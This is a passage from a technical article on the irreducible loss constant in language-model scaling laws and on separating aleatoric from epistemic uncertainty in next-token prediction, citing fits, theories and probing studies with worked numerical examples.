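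Henighan and colleagues reported no constant for language because, they wrote, even the largest models of the time did not allow a meaningful estimate. The scaling exponent was much smaller for text than for images, so the loss fell more slowly as models grew. Making a model ten times larger removed 42% of the reducible loss on the small images, and the curve soon levelled off towards the constant. The same increase lowered the total loss on text by 15%, and the curve had not visibly begun to level off.

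### The 2022 fit and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues did fit a floor for language. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and described the losses with

loss ≈ E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens. (This is the formula from the first section with E in place of ε and N in place of M.) They derived it by splitting the loss into three parts. One is the loss of the best possible predictor, which is the entropy by definition. The next is the extra loss of the best transformer with N parameters, and the last is the extra loss from training that transformer on only D tokens, seen once. They therefore wrote that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text."

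The split is exact, but treating its second and third parts as power laws is an assumption, and the estimate of E depends on it.

The estimated constant also depends on doing the fit properly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. They then refitted the same formula without five outliers.

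| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Two mistakes explain most of the discrepancy. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers small enough to trigger its stopping rule before it reached the best fit. The team behind the 2022 paper confirmed this. The early stop also explains the paper's implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

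The corrected fit implies that the optimal ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is what Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, their main model. Their own formula implied about 70.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens. With the printed values, its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats per token

and with the corrected ones it is

1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97 nats per token.

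The totals differ by less than 2%, and the parameter terms are almost identical. But the data term falls by more than half, and the constant rises to make up for it. The first fit puts Chinchilla 0.25 nats above the floor, and the second puts it 0.16 above. (The unrounded 2022 values give a total of 1.92, of which 0.23 is reducible.) So two formulas that predict nearly the same loss give estimates of how much Chinchilla still had to learn that differ by a third or more.

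Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for E, which puts the 2022 value about four standard errors from their estimate. That standard error covers the variation due to which runs were in the sample. They calculate it by assuming that the formula holds as model size and data go to infinity, which is doubtful.

### The constant in bits per character

Converting E to bits per character requires the average number of characters per token, which Kaplan and colleagues give as 4.3 for their web text. With that average, the two values of E are 0.57 and 0.61 bits per character. With five characters per token, they would be 0.49 and 0.52.

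Hoffmann and colleagues used different text, so 4.3 characters per token could be wrong for their models, but Chinchilla's test results suggest that it is about right. At that ratio, Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 to 1.97 nats per token converts to 0.65 or 0.66 bits per character. Its measured loss on the Pile, a public collection of test texts, was 0.67 bits per byte for web pages and 0.68 for one set of books.

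The constant is close to Shannon's lower bound of 0.6, or slightly below it. It can be lower without contradicting him because these models use far more context than his 100 letters and predict different text, some of it much easier. Chinchilla's loss was only 0.34 bits per byte on computer code, 0.48 on legal texts and 0.50 on biomedical papers, but 1.03 on chat logs from a technical support channel. These losses were measured rather than extrapolated, although the model may have memorised some of the code.

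### What the constant depends on

Like any floor on loss, E depends on the mixture of text. Here the mixture was 45% general web pages, 30% books, 10% news, 10% C4 (a collection of web text), 4% code and 1% Wikipedia. A mixture with more code and fewer books would have a lower E.

E also depends on the tokenizer, because it is measured in nats per token. In the image experiments of Henighan and colleagues, the same photographs had fitted floors of 3.12, 2.64 and 2.20 nats per token at three resolutions, and 3.99 or 3.07 when another network had first compressed them into codes. Part of the difference arises because larger images contain more detail, but part comes only from the encoding.

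E may also include a shortfall due to the architecture and training method. If transformers of this kind, trained this way, can't learn some regularity in text at any size, their loss will level off above the entropy, and E will include the difference. A pattern that takes a very long calculation to detect would be an example. We can't tell this shortfall from true randomness by looking at the loss curve.

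This raises E. Extrapolation can raise or lower it, so the fitted E, unlike a measured loss on unseen text, is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the entropy.

### How a slow decline imitates a floor

Consider two formulas for the loss, where x is the computation used in training as a multiple of what the smallest model used:

Curve A: 1.80 + 1.20 × x^(−0.18)

Curve B: 1.50 + 1.49 × x^(−0.131)

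Suppose a laboratory has trained models up to x = 100.

| Computation, x | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 10,000 | 2.03 | 1.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| No limit | 1.80 | 1.50 |

Up to x = 100, the curves differ by at most 0.01 nats, which is about the precision with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the chart. Yet the curves' floors are 0.3 nats apart. Curve B has a lower floor and approaches it more slowly, and these differences nearly cancel within the observed range. The published fits show a more extreme version of this trade-off. Kaplan and colleagues used no floor and found an exponent of 0.076 for model size, while Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.34 with a floor of 1.69.

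*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) studied this problem systematically by fitting a constant plus a power law to ten artificial data points, which had 2% noise and covered a 10,000-fold range of computation. Two fits matched the points almost equally well, with fitting errors less than 0.12% apart. When extended to 300 times the largest computation in the data, the two curves differed by a factor of 75 in the computation needed to reach a given loss.

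The formula that generated the artificial data has no floor. It is a power law whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through the range, and it gives a loss of about 0.045 at 300 times the largest computation. Mlodozeniec and Frei calculated what every fit within 1% of the best one would predict there, and got predictions from 0.12 to 0.24. All of them are far too high, because the fitted formula could account for the slowdown only with a constant. The spread among good fits therefore understates the uncertainty about a floor when the fitted formula is wrong.

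They found similar ambiguity in real training runs, including those of Hoffmann and colleagues and those for Meta's Llama 3. At the same 300-fold distance, estimates of the computation needed for a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146 among fits at least as good as the standard procedure's. Some of this spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible. The artificial example shows that better optimisation alone would not remove the ambiguity.

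A fitted scaling law can also have a floor where theory predicts none. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes networks that compress a language model's internal activity and then reconstruct it. A large enough network can reconstruct its input perfectly, so the researchers expected no irreducible loss, but their formula fitted much better with a constant. They suspect that some parts of the activity have less structure than others, and that the loss on the least structured parts falls extremely slowly. On pure random noise, they measured an exponent of 0.04. At that rate, making the network a thousand times larger removes only 24% of the loss, which would look like a floor on most charts.

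Text could easily behave in the same way. Models learn spelling and common grammar quickly but need enormous amounts of data to learn obscure facts and rare languages. If the loss from each of these declined with its own exponent, the total would look like one power law plus a constant over any range that a laboratory can test. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a hint of this problem in their own data. The relation between computation and the best achievable loss was slightly curved, so small and large models gave different projections.

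### Attempts to split or derive the loss

A theory of why loss falls might help identify the floor if loss curves alone cannot. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 propose such a theory or try to isolate the part of the loss that changes with scale.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, start from the rank of the correct token in the model's list of candidates. Let p be the distribution of these ranks over a test text, so that its first entry is the share of tokens the model ranked first. Let q be the typical probability the model gave to the correct token at each rank, rescaled to add up to 1, and let C be the total before rescaling. The loss is then exactly

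loss = (entropy of p) + (divergence of q from p) − log C

Yan and colleagues measured the three terms in 32 models spanning five orders of magnitude in size. The first term, which they call error-entropy, fell roughly as a power law with model size, while the other two showed no consistent trend. Error-entropy made up nearly 90% of the loss in the smallest models and a smaller share in larger ones. They conclude that only error-entropy scales, and that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than expected because the other terms make up more of it.

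The data support the first claim only weakly. Across all models, a power law explains 86% of the variation in error-entropy on Wikipedia and 84% of the variation in the loss. The split also does not separate the text's randomness from the model's mistakes. Error-entropy is Shannon's upper bound from the guessing game, with a model as the guesser, so it can never fall below the entropy of the text. If a perfect predictor always faces three candidates with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its error-entropy is 1.49 bits, which is the whole entropy, and the other two terms are zero. Because error-entropy has this floor, a pure power law for it must break down too.

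Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text. One is how fast the entropy of the next token falls as the context grows. If H(n) is the entropy given n earlier tokens, they assume that

H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^(−γ)

The other is how fast the statistical connection between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, which they take to be n^(−β). A sample of D tokens contains random noise of about 1/√D, and a model cannot learn from connections weaker than the noise. Setting n^(−β) equal to 1/√D shows that the model can use context up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2β)). If it quickly learns everything within that distance, its loss is the entropy at that distance, and therefore

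loss − H(∞) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The predicted exponent has no parameters fitted to loss against data. It matched the slopes for small transformers trained on Wikipedia articles and on machine-written children's stories, especially with long contexts.

This is the best available argument that the constant is related to entropy, since in the derivation the constant is the entropy rate. But the argument holds only while the usable distance is much shorter than the model's context window. Beyond that point, the loss approaches the entropy at the model's context length. The experiments don't measure H(∞) either. To compare models at different context lengths, Cagnetta and colleagues treat H(n) as proportional to n^(−γ), which amounts to setting the entropy rate to zero. This worked well over the range they studied, which is another sign that we can learn little about the limit from such data.

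Other derivations also concern the reducible part of the loss. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from the steep fall in frequency from common words to rare ones, and derives from it the growth of vocabulary with text length, then Hilberg's power law for entropy, and finally the scaling law. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, solve a toy model that predicts each token from the one before, and obtain its excess loss as a function of the network's width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) attributes part of the loss to many tokens being represented in a limited number of dimensions. Doubling the width halves that part, but the uncertainty over whether "cats" or "dogs" follows "I like" remains. These theories may explain why the reducible loss falls as a power law,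 but they do not give a value for the constant.

### Why researchers keep the constant

Dropping the constant would make predictions worse. A pure power law drawn through the first and last observed points of curve A misses the middle point by about 0.05 nats, five times the gap between A and B. At x = 10,000 it predicts a loss of 1.80, well below both curves. Yan and colleagues say that OpenAI added a constant to its own formula when the loss of larger models began to fall more slowly than a pure power law predicts.

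Over short extrapolations, plausible constants give nearly the same predictions. At ten times the largest computation in the example, A and B differ by only 0.04 nats. Longer extrapolations sometimes work too. Mlodozeniec and Frei used data from Delphi, an open set of models. Delphi's developers report that their scaling law held for runs with up to 300 times as much computation as the runs they fitted.

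Predictions do become less accurate farther from the fitted range, though. *Skaling* (2026) tested the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues on a large collection of training runs. Its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it, and four times as large when the fit used a thinner selection of runs. An alternative formula keeps E but raises the sum of the other two terms to a further fitted power. The alternative roughly halved the error inside the range. Far outside the range, it cut the error by more than four-fifths with the thinner selection but made little difference with the full data.

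The constant E does not affect the decision that Hoffmann and colleagues cared about, which was how to choose N and D to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. Adding the same E to every option does not change which one is best. This may partly explain why *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) could confirm their practical advice despite the errors in their fit. The entropy of the text also cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from another's on the same text with the same context, so the difference in loss is exactly the difference between the models' divergences from the true distribution.

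## Which uncertainty lies in the text and which in the model?

A scaling law describes the loss on a whole body of text, but one can also ask whether a better predictor would have been less uncertain about a single token. If a predictor that knew the true probabilities would still be uncertain, the uncertainty is aleatoric (relating to chance). If the uncertainty comes from something the model has not learned or cannot compute, it is epistemic (relating to knowledge). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster. She may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Or her best estimate may be 20%, but based on so little data that the real chance could be quite different, which is epistemic uncertainty.

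When the loss is split into entropy and divergence, the entropy is the aleatoric part and the divergence is the extra loss from whatever the model has failed to learn or compute. The entropy of the model's own prediction measures neither part. In the earlier example, three tokens had true probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which give an entropy of 1.5 bits. The model that gave them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 had a loss of 1.67 bits, but the entropy of its prediction is only 1.16 bits, so it looks more certain than a perfect predictor would. A model that knows nothing and gives each token a third has a predictive entropy and a loss of 1.58 bits, of which 1.5 bits come from the text. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, therefore warns that the entropy of a model's predictions cannot by itself separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

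### Comparing several models

The usual way to separate them is to use an ensemble, a set of models that all fit the training data but may disagree elsewhere. The formula is

epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

and the last term counts as the aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose every model gives heads and tails 50% each. The average prediction has an entropy of one bit, and so does each individual prediction, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Now suppose half the models are certain of heads and half are certain of tails. The average prediction is still 50% each, but the individual entropies are zero, so the whole bit is epistemic. If half the models say 90% heads and half say 10%, the formula gives 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.53 of epistemic.

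The formula agrees with the split of the loss into entropy and divergence if one of the models is exactly right and each is equally likely to be the right one. Predicting with the average of the models then gives an expected loss equal to the entropy of that average. Predicting with the right model would give an expected loss equal to the average entropy of the models. The difference between the two losses is the expected divergence between the right model and the average.

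These conditions are hard to meet. Models trained in similar ways make some of the same mistakes, and the formula detects only disagreement. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, argue that methods of this type neglect model bias, the error that comes from the models' own limits. If no model in an ensemble can multiply large numbers, they will all spread their probability over the possible digits of a product, and the formula will attribute this uncertainty to chance even though the product has only one correct value.

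Even an ideal ensemble can mislead when data are scarce. For a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.28 of epistemic before the first toss. But the 0.28 is an average over all possible biases. If the coin has two heads, the whole bit of uncertainty will disappear with more tosses, and if the coin is fair, none of it will. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested the formula on problems nearly this simple, where they could do the calculation exactly and enough data was sure to reveal the truth. With few observations, its estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear could still be far off. They suggest that in some earlier studies with little data, assuming that all the uncertainty would disappear would have been more accurate than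 using the formula.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) report in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* that Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates in twelve methods. The aleatoric estimate was also about as good as the epistemic one at detecting unfamiliar inputs, a task meant for the epistemic estimate.

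For large language models, a proper ensemble would require several expensive training runs. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), nobody has a practical way to estimate the epistemic term of this formula at that scale, so the study uses an approximation based on variance.

### Six uncertain tokens

Some examples show how much the two categories leave out. The middle column gives the uncertainty of a reader who considers all the options equally likely.

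| What comes next | Bits | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The result of a fair coin toss in a news story | 1 | Another report of the same toss |
| "Big" or "large" | 1 | Nothing, though the writer's habits help |
| A stranger's telephone number, seven digits | 23.3 | A directory |
| A distant digit of pi | 3.3 | A long calculation |
| The input to a hash function, 128 random bits, after the hash | 128 | A calculation that nobody can do in practice |
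| The culprit in a detective story, six suspects | 2.6 | Reasoning from the clues |

The fair coin is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses it because no extra context or training data would allow a better prediction than 50%. This is true of a future toss, but a news story about a match reports a toss that has already happened, and a model may have seen another report of the same match. In a novel, the author chooses the result to suit the plot, and an attentive reader may predict it.

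The choice between "big" and "large" is closer to pure chance, because no fact about the world favours either word, but a model can still learn how often a writer uses each. If a writer uses "large" 70% of the time, the entropy is 0.88 bits, and a model that assigns each word a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit.

The telephone number involves no chance, since only one number is right, but a reader who has never seen it could not work it out, however intelligent. For a digit of pi, the reader already has all the information needed, because a short program can produce any digit. But a model that must answer after a fixed amount of computation cannot run that program for long enough to reach a distant digit, so unless it has memorised the digit, it can do no better than a one-in-ten guess. The detective story lies between these cases. In a fair one the clues point to the culprit, so a good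 enough reasoner would have little uncertainty left, while a careless reader may be guessing among six names. Even the good reasoner would have some uncertainty, because the author might have planned another twist.

The hash example comes from Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A hash function turns any input into a random-looking string. The hash is easy to compute, but for a good hash function nobody knows a feasible way to recover an unpredictable input from it. Some web pages print the hash first and then the input. Whoever made the page only had to compute the hash, but a model that reads from left to right would have to reverse the function to predict the input. Yudkowsky gives a similar example with a product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. He adds more ordinary cases, such as the results section of a scientific paper, where the researchers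 could look up what happened in their experiment but a model has to predict it.

He concludes that predicting human text is a harder task than being a human, so the training objective does not limit a model to human ability. Some commenters objected that he was comparing unlike things, and that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach. Others replied that he was only describing the incentive, since a model that got better than humans at such inferences would have a lower loss. The hash example supports both sides, because a model that could reverse hashes would get a lower loss, but there is no reason to expect training to produce one.

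The entropy of the next token is zero for pi and zero or almost zero for the hash, since two inputs can in principle share a hash. A predictor with unlimited computing power would be certain of the answer. The whole loss on these tokens is therefore divergence, the part that a better model could in principle remove, although no feasible amount of training would remove it for the hash.

### Entropy for a limited reader

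Two lines of work replace Shannon's ideal predictor with one that has limited abilities. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use. V might contain all linear formulas, or all neural networks of a certain type and size. The V-entropy of Y given X is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can reach:

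H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-entropy is Shannon's entropy. Adding predictors to V can only lower the V-entropy or leave it unchanged. The usable information X gives about Y is the drop in Y's V-entropy when the predictor is given X.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with intercepted messages. In Shannon's theory, an encrypted message carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted one, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But the encrypted message contains almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting it creates usable information, whereas in Shannon's theory no processing of a message can add to what it reveals about something else.

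V-entropy makes it possible to divide a model's loss into three parts:

loss = entropy + (V-entropy − entropy) + (loss − V-entropy)

If V is the set of all networks that a developer could build with a given design and budget, the middle part is the loss from patterns in the text that none of them can use, such as the link between a hash and its input. The last part is the loss that a better-trained network of the same kind could still remove.

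Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the reader's computing time instead, and also measure how much there is to learn. For a given dataset and time limit, they consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit. They choose the one that minimises

length of the program + expected length of the data when compressed with it

both in bits. The second length is the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random to the reader. The first is what they call epiplexity, the amount of structure the reader can extract. A repeated pattern has little of either, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since no program does better than a simple one that gives each side 50%.

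Time-bounded entropy differs most sharply from Shannon entropy for the output of a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that looks random. If a secure generator expands 128 random bits into a million, the output has a Shannon entropy of only 128 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any reader limited to a feasible amount of computation, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to the full million bits and its epiplexity is almost zero. Strictly, the theorem concerns what happens as the seed gets longer, and the proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

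They also tested the idea on language models, using rows of 64 cells that are each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. The starting row fully determines the answer, so the answer's entropy given that row is zero under every rule. Under rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the loss quickly fell to its minimum. Under rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and apparent disorder, the loss kept falling slowly throughout training. Under rule 30 the loss did not fall, so the data would look like pure noise to anyone who saw only the loss curve.

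A model's loss can also depend on the order of the data. In Shannon's theory, the entropy of a pair is the same whichever half comes first, so a page containing 128 random bits and their 256-bit hash has an entropy of 128 bits in either order. If the random bits come first, a model that can compute the hash has a loss of 128 bits. If the hash comes first, a model that cannot reverse it has a loss of about 256 bits on the hash, which looks random, and then nearly 128 more on the input. The total is about three times the entropy. Finzi and colleagues found a milder version of this effect with eight steps of rule 30. Their model's loss reached the entropy when the model predicted forwards in time, but stayed above it when the model predicted backwards.

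Ordinary text shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Finzi and colleagues report that several studies have found that language models reach a lower loss on English from left to right than on the same text in reverse. A whole passage has the same entropy in either direction, and the forward model's average loss on unseen text cannot be below that entropy. The backward model's reducible loss must therefore be at least as large as the difference between the two losses. This shows, without any estimate of the entropy, that some of the loss on real text comes from the model, but it does not give a minimum for the forward model's error.

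### Sorting the tokens of real text

A direct test would need the true probabilities for ordinary text, which nobody has. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues used a larger model's predictions instead. If a small model is uncertain about a token and a much larger one is not, the token was predictable and the small model's uncertainty was epistemic. If both models are uncertain, Ahdritz and colleagues call the uncertainty "aleatoric-like". In their example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many.

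The main experiment paired Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with larger versions that had 30 and 65 billion parameters. The text came from about 71,600 Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that the larger model could not have memorised them. Ahdritz and colleagues selected tokens on which the small model's prediction had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, then kept only those on which the larger model's entropy was either close to zero or also between 2 and 3 bits. The tokens on which the larger model was nearly certain tended to be dates, names and technical terms.

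They then trained a probe, a small classifier whose only input is the small model's internal activity, to tell the two groups apart. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random token from one group above a random token from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Text | 7 and 30 billion | 7 and 65 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, using only the small model's entropy | 0.54 | 0.54 |
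| Wikipedia, linear probe | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The probes in the last three rows were trained only on Wikipedia, so they must have learned something more general than features specific to encyclopedia articles. The small model's activations evidently contain information about whether a token is predictable that the uncertainty of its prediction does not reveal. The results were weaker for Pythia, another family of models, with AUCs of 0.87 on Wikipedia and 0.67 on code.

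The high figures are partly due to an easier version of the task, since Ahdritz and colleagues had removed the tokens that fell between the two groups. When they put these back and divided the groups at 1 bit, accuracy for the pair of models with 7 and 65 billion parameters fell from 85% to about 75%. The test sets also contained equal numbers of tokens from each group, so the study does not show what share of the small model's uncertainty is epistemic, and a probe that works on balanced groups could still make many mistakes on ordinary text.

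Their second method needs no larger model. It gives the small model a prompt followed by one of its own candidate tokens, then a marker for a new document, then the prompt again. If the model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge, it should repeat the candidate. If many continuations are possible, one example should make little difference. This worked well in an artificial test, where a small network learned to copy the supplied answer when a question had a fixed answer and to ignore it when the answer was random each time. On Wikipedia the results were modest. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC was between 0.68 and 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 from entropy alone. Without the marker between documents the method was hardly better than entropy, and with Pythia it failed completely. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2024) also uses repeated prompting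 to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

All the labels in the Wikipedia experiments depend on the larger model, which has also failed to learn many things. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their "aleatoric-like" group contains real randomness along with anything else that neither model can predict. A distant digit of pi and a stranger's telephone number would both go into this group, and so would the input to a hash, however large the second model was. The researchers tried to build a better test from a database of facts, with questions that have one answer (which country is Stockholm in?) and reversed questions that have many (name a place in Sweden), but they could not get enough varied prompts or make the models behave as expected.

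A more exact method is possible when the same question has several independent answers. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model to predict two answers in turn, with the first visible while it predicts the second. If the model's first prediction already matches the true probabilities, seeing the first answer should not change its prediction for the second. For example, a model that gives heads 50% because the coin is fair should still give 50% after seeing one head. But if the coin has either two heads or two tails and the model can't tell which, one head should move its prediction from 50% to 100%. The size of the change therefore measures how much of the uncertainty lies in the model. The paper proves that this works if the model's predictions for pairs are well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the pairs occur.

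*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea to more answers per question, and guarantees that the estimated aleatoric uncertainty is right on average over the cases where the model makes the same prediction. It too needs several independent answers per question, and the data required grows very fast with the number of possible answers. Crowdsourced labeling can provide several answers, but a long passage of ordinary text usually has only one continuation.

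Much of the later work looks at whole answers to questions instead of single tokens. This avoids treating a choice between synonyms as ignorance, but questions with several correct answers are still a problem. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and found that standard uncertainty scores rose on such questions even when the reply was correct, which made correct replies harder to tell from mistakes. When a question was ambiguous, the model often answered just one reading with apparent confidence, so the scores stayed low. *MAQA* (2024) likewise found that uncertainty scores were worse at detecting errors on questions with several answers.

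*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that a model's answers are a poor guide to whether a question is ambiguous. "Who won the championship in 2024?" could refer to many sports. A model that knows nothing about any of them may give the same guess for every reading, which hides the ambiguity. It may also give different guesses for two wordings of the same reading, which suggests ambiguity where there is none. The study's method compares the possible readings directly, before the model answers. It detected ambiguity better than the answer-based methods, but it does not measure what the model knows.

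### Is the distinction well defined?

Some researchers think the distinction is confused. Kirchhof and colleagues show that common definitions contradict each other even in simple cases. Suppose a learner has ruled out every theory of a coin except two: that it always lands heads, and that it always lands tails. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining theories, but near its minimum if it means the number of theories that remain.

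Aleatoric uncertainty has the same problem. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will leave some error however much data there is. Some definitions call this error aleatoric because more data cannot reduce it, and others call it epistemic because a better type of model could. Similarly, a chatbot's uncertainty about what a user wants seems irreducible given the conversation so far, but it could disappear if the chatbot asked a question. Kirchhof and colleagues cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who hold that the two labels only express which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

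Bickford Smith and colleagues make the related complaint that researchers use "aleatoric" for four generally different quantities: the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, the average entropy of an ensemble, and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. They argue that one has to specify a loss function, a learning method and a policy for collecting more data before one can say how much uncertainty is reducible. The irreducible part is the uncertainty the learner should expect to have left after collecting data under that policy forever.

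The best reply to these critics is that measuring language model loss settles most of what they find unsettled. The loss function is the negative logarithm, and the evaluator chooses the collection of text and the context length. Once the probabilities behind that text are fixed, the entropy and the divergence are definite numbers, even if nobody can calculate them, and the entropy does not depend on the model. Bickford Smith and colleagues use the same split. In their framework, a model's expected score minus the spread of the test data equals its discrepancy from that data, and with logarithmic loss this is the cross-entropy minus the entropy. They mainly criticize the estimators and the habit of giving several quantities one name. The chatbot example also fits this account, because a user's answer lengthens the context, and the entropy given a longer context is a different number.

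The reply does not justify the words "reducible" and "irreducible". The divergence includes the error from fitting a straight line to a curve and the loss on the hash, but no way of collecting text would remove either without a change in the type of model. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) responds to Bickford Smith and colleagues by giving this kind of error its own term, bias, separate from the terms for uncertainty. The three-part split based on V-entropy does something similar for loss. Two categories are too few in both cases. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey, also calls the traditional division too crude for language models, but possibly useful as a conceptual foundation.

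The reply also assumes that the text has true probabilities, but the probabilities of a telephone number can depend on how we describe the text's source. If a thousand web pages give the same shop's number, a predictor who knew the true probabilities for web text would know the number, so the entropy of its digits is zero and any error in predicting them is due to the model. If a private person's number appears on only one page, there is no frequency to know. We could treat that page as a draw from a larger population of pages that might have been written, in some of which the person has a different number. The entropy is then 23 bits. We could also treat the number as a fixed fact about the person, which makes the entropy zero. The text gives us no basis for choosing between these descriptions.

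## What is lost by scoring a model against the one word that was written?

A text records only one outcome for each context, whatever the true probabilities were. If an author wrote "large" where "big" would have done equally well, training and testing both treat "large" as the only right answer. This does little harm in training, because the effects of individual word choices average out over many similar contexts. A test on a large sample also gives a reliable average score, but it is very weak evidence of whether the model's probabilities were right in any particular context.

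### How training gets probabilities from single words

To make a prediction, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Training compares these probabilities with a one-hot target, which gives probability 1 to the token that came next and 0 to every other token. The zeros remove all the other terms from the cross-entropy, leaving

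loss = −log q(next token) = −(logit of next token) + log(sum of exponentials)

The gradient measures how quickly the loss changes when each logit changes. Differentiating the formula gives, for any token k,

gradient = q(k) − y(k)

where y(k) is 1 for the token that came next and 0 otherwise. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so it raises the logit of the token that came next and lowers all the others.

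In the earlier example, three tokens have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and a model gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Token that came next | How often | Gradient, first token | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second | 25% | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Third | 25% | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Average | | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Each label on its own pushes the model towards certainty about one token, but the average gradient with respect to the logits is exactly the model's distribution minus the true one. A gradient descent step therefore lowers the first token's logit, because the model gives that token too much probability, and raises the other two. The average gradient is zero only when the model's probabilities are correct.

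Long contexts almost never repeat, so this average can't come from a single context. Training works anyway because the same parameters produce the predictions for many similar contexts, and the labels from all of them shape those parameters. When a passage does appear many times in the training data, every copy has the same label, so the average target is one-hot and training pushes the model towards reciting the passage.

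### One context gives one observation

An evaluator judging a prediction in a particular context has only one observed word to score it against, so the loss can't be averaged over many outcomes. Suppose two continuations are equally likely. The best model gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 nats whichever one occurs. A second model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, so its loss is 0.11 nats if the first occurs and 2.30 if the second does. Its average loss is 1.20 nats, 0.51 worse than the best model's. But the second model scores better in half of all cases, and an evaluator who saw only one of those cases would rank the two models wrongly.

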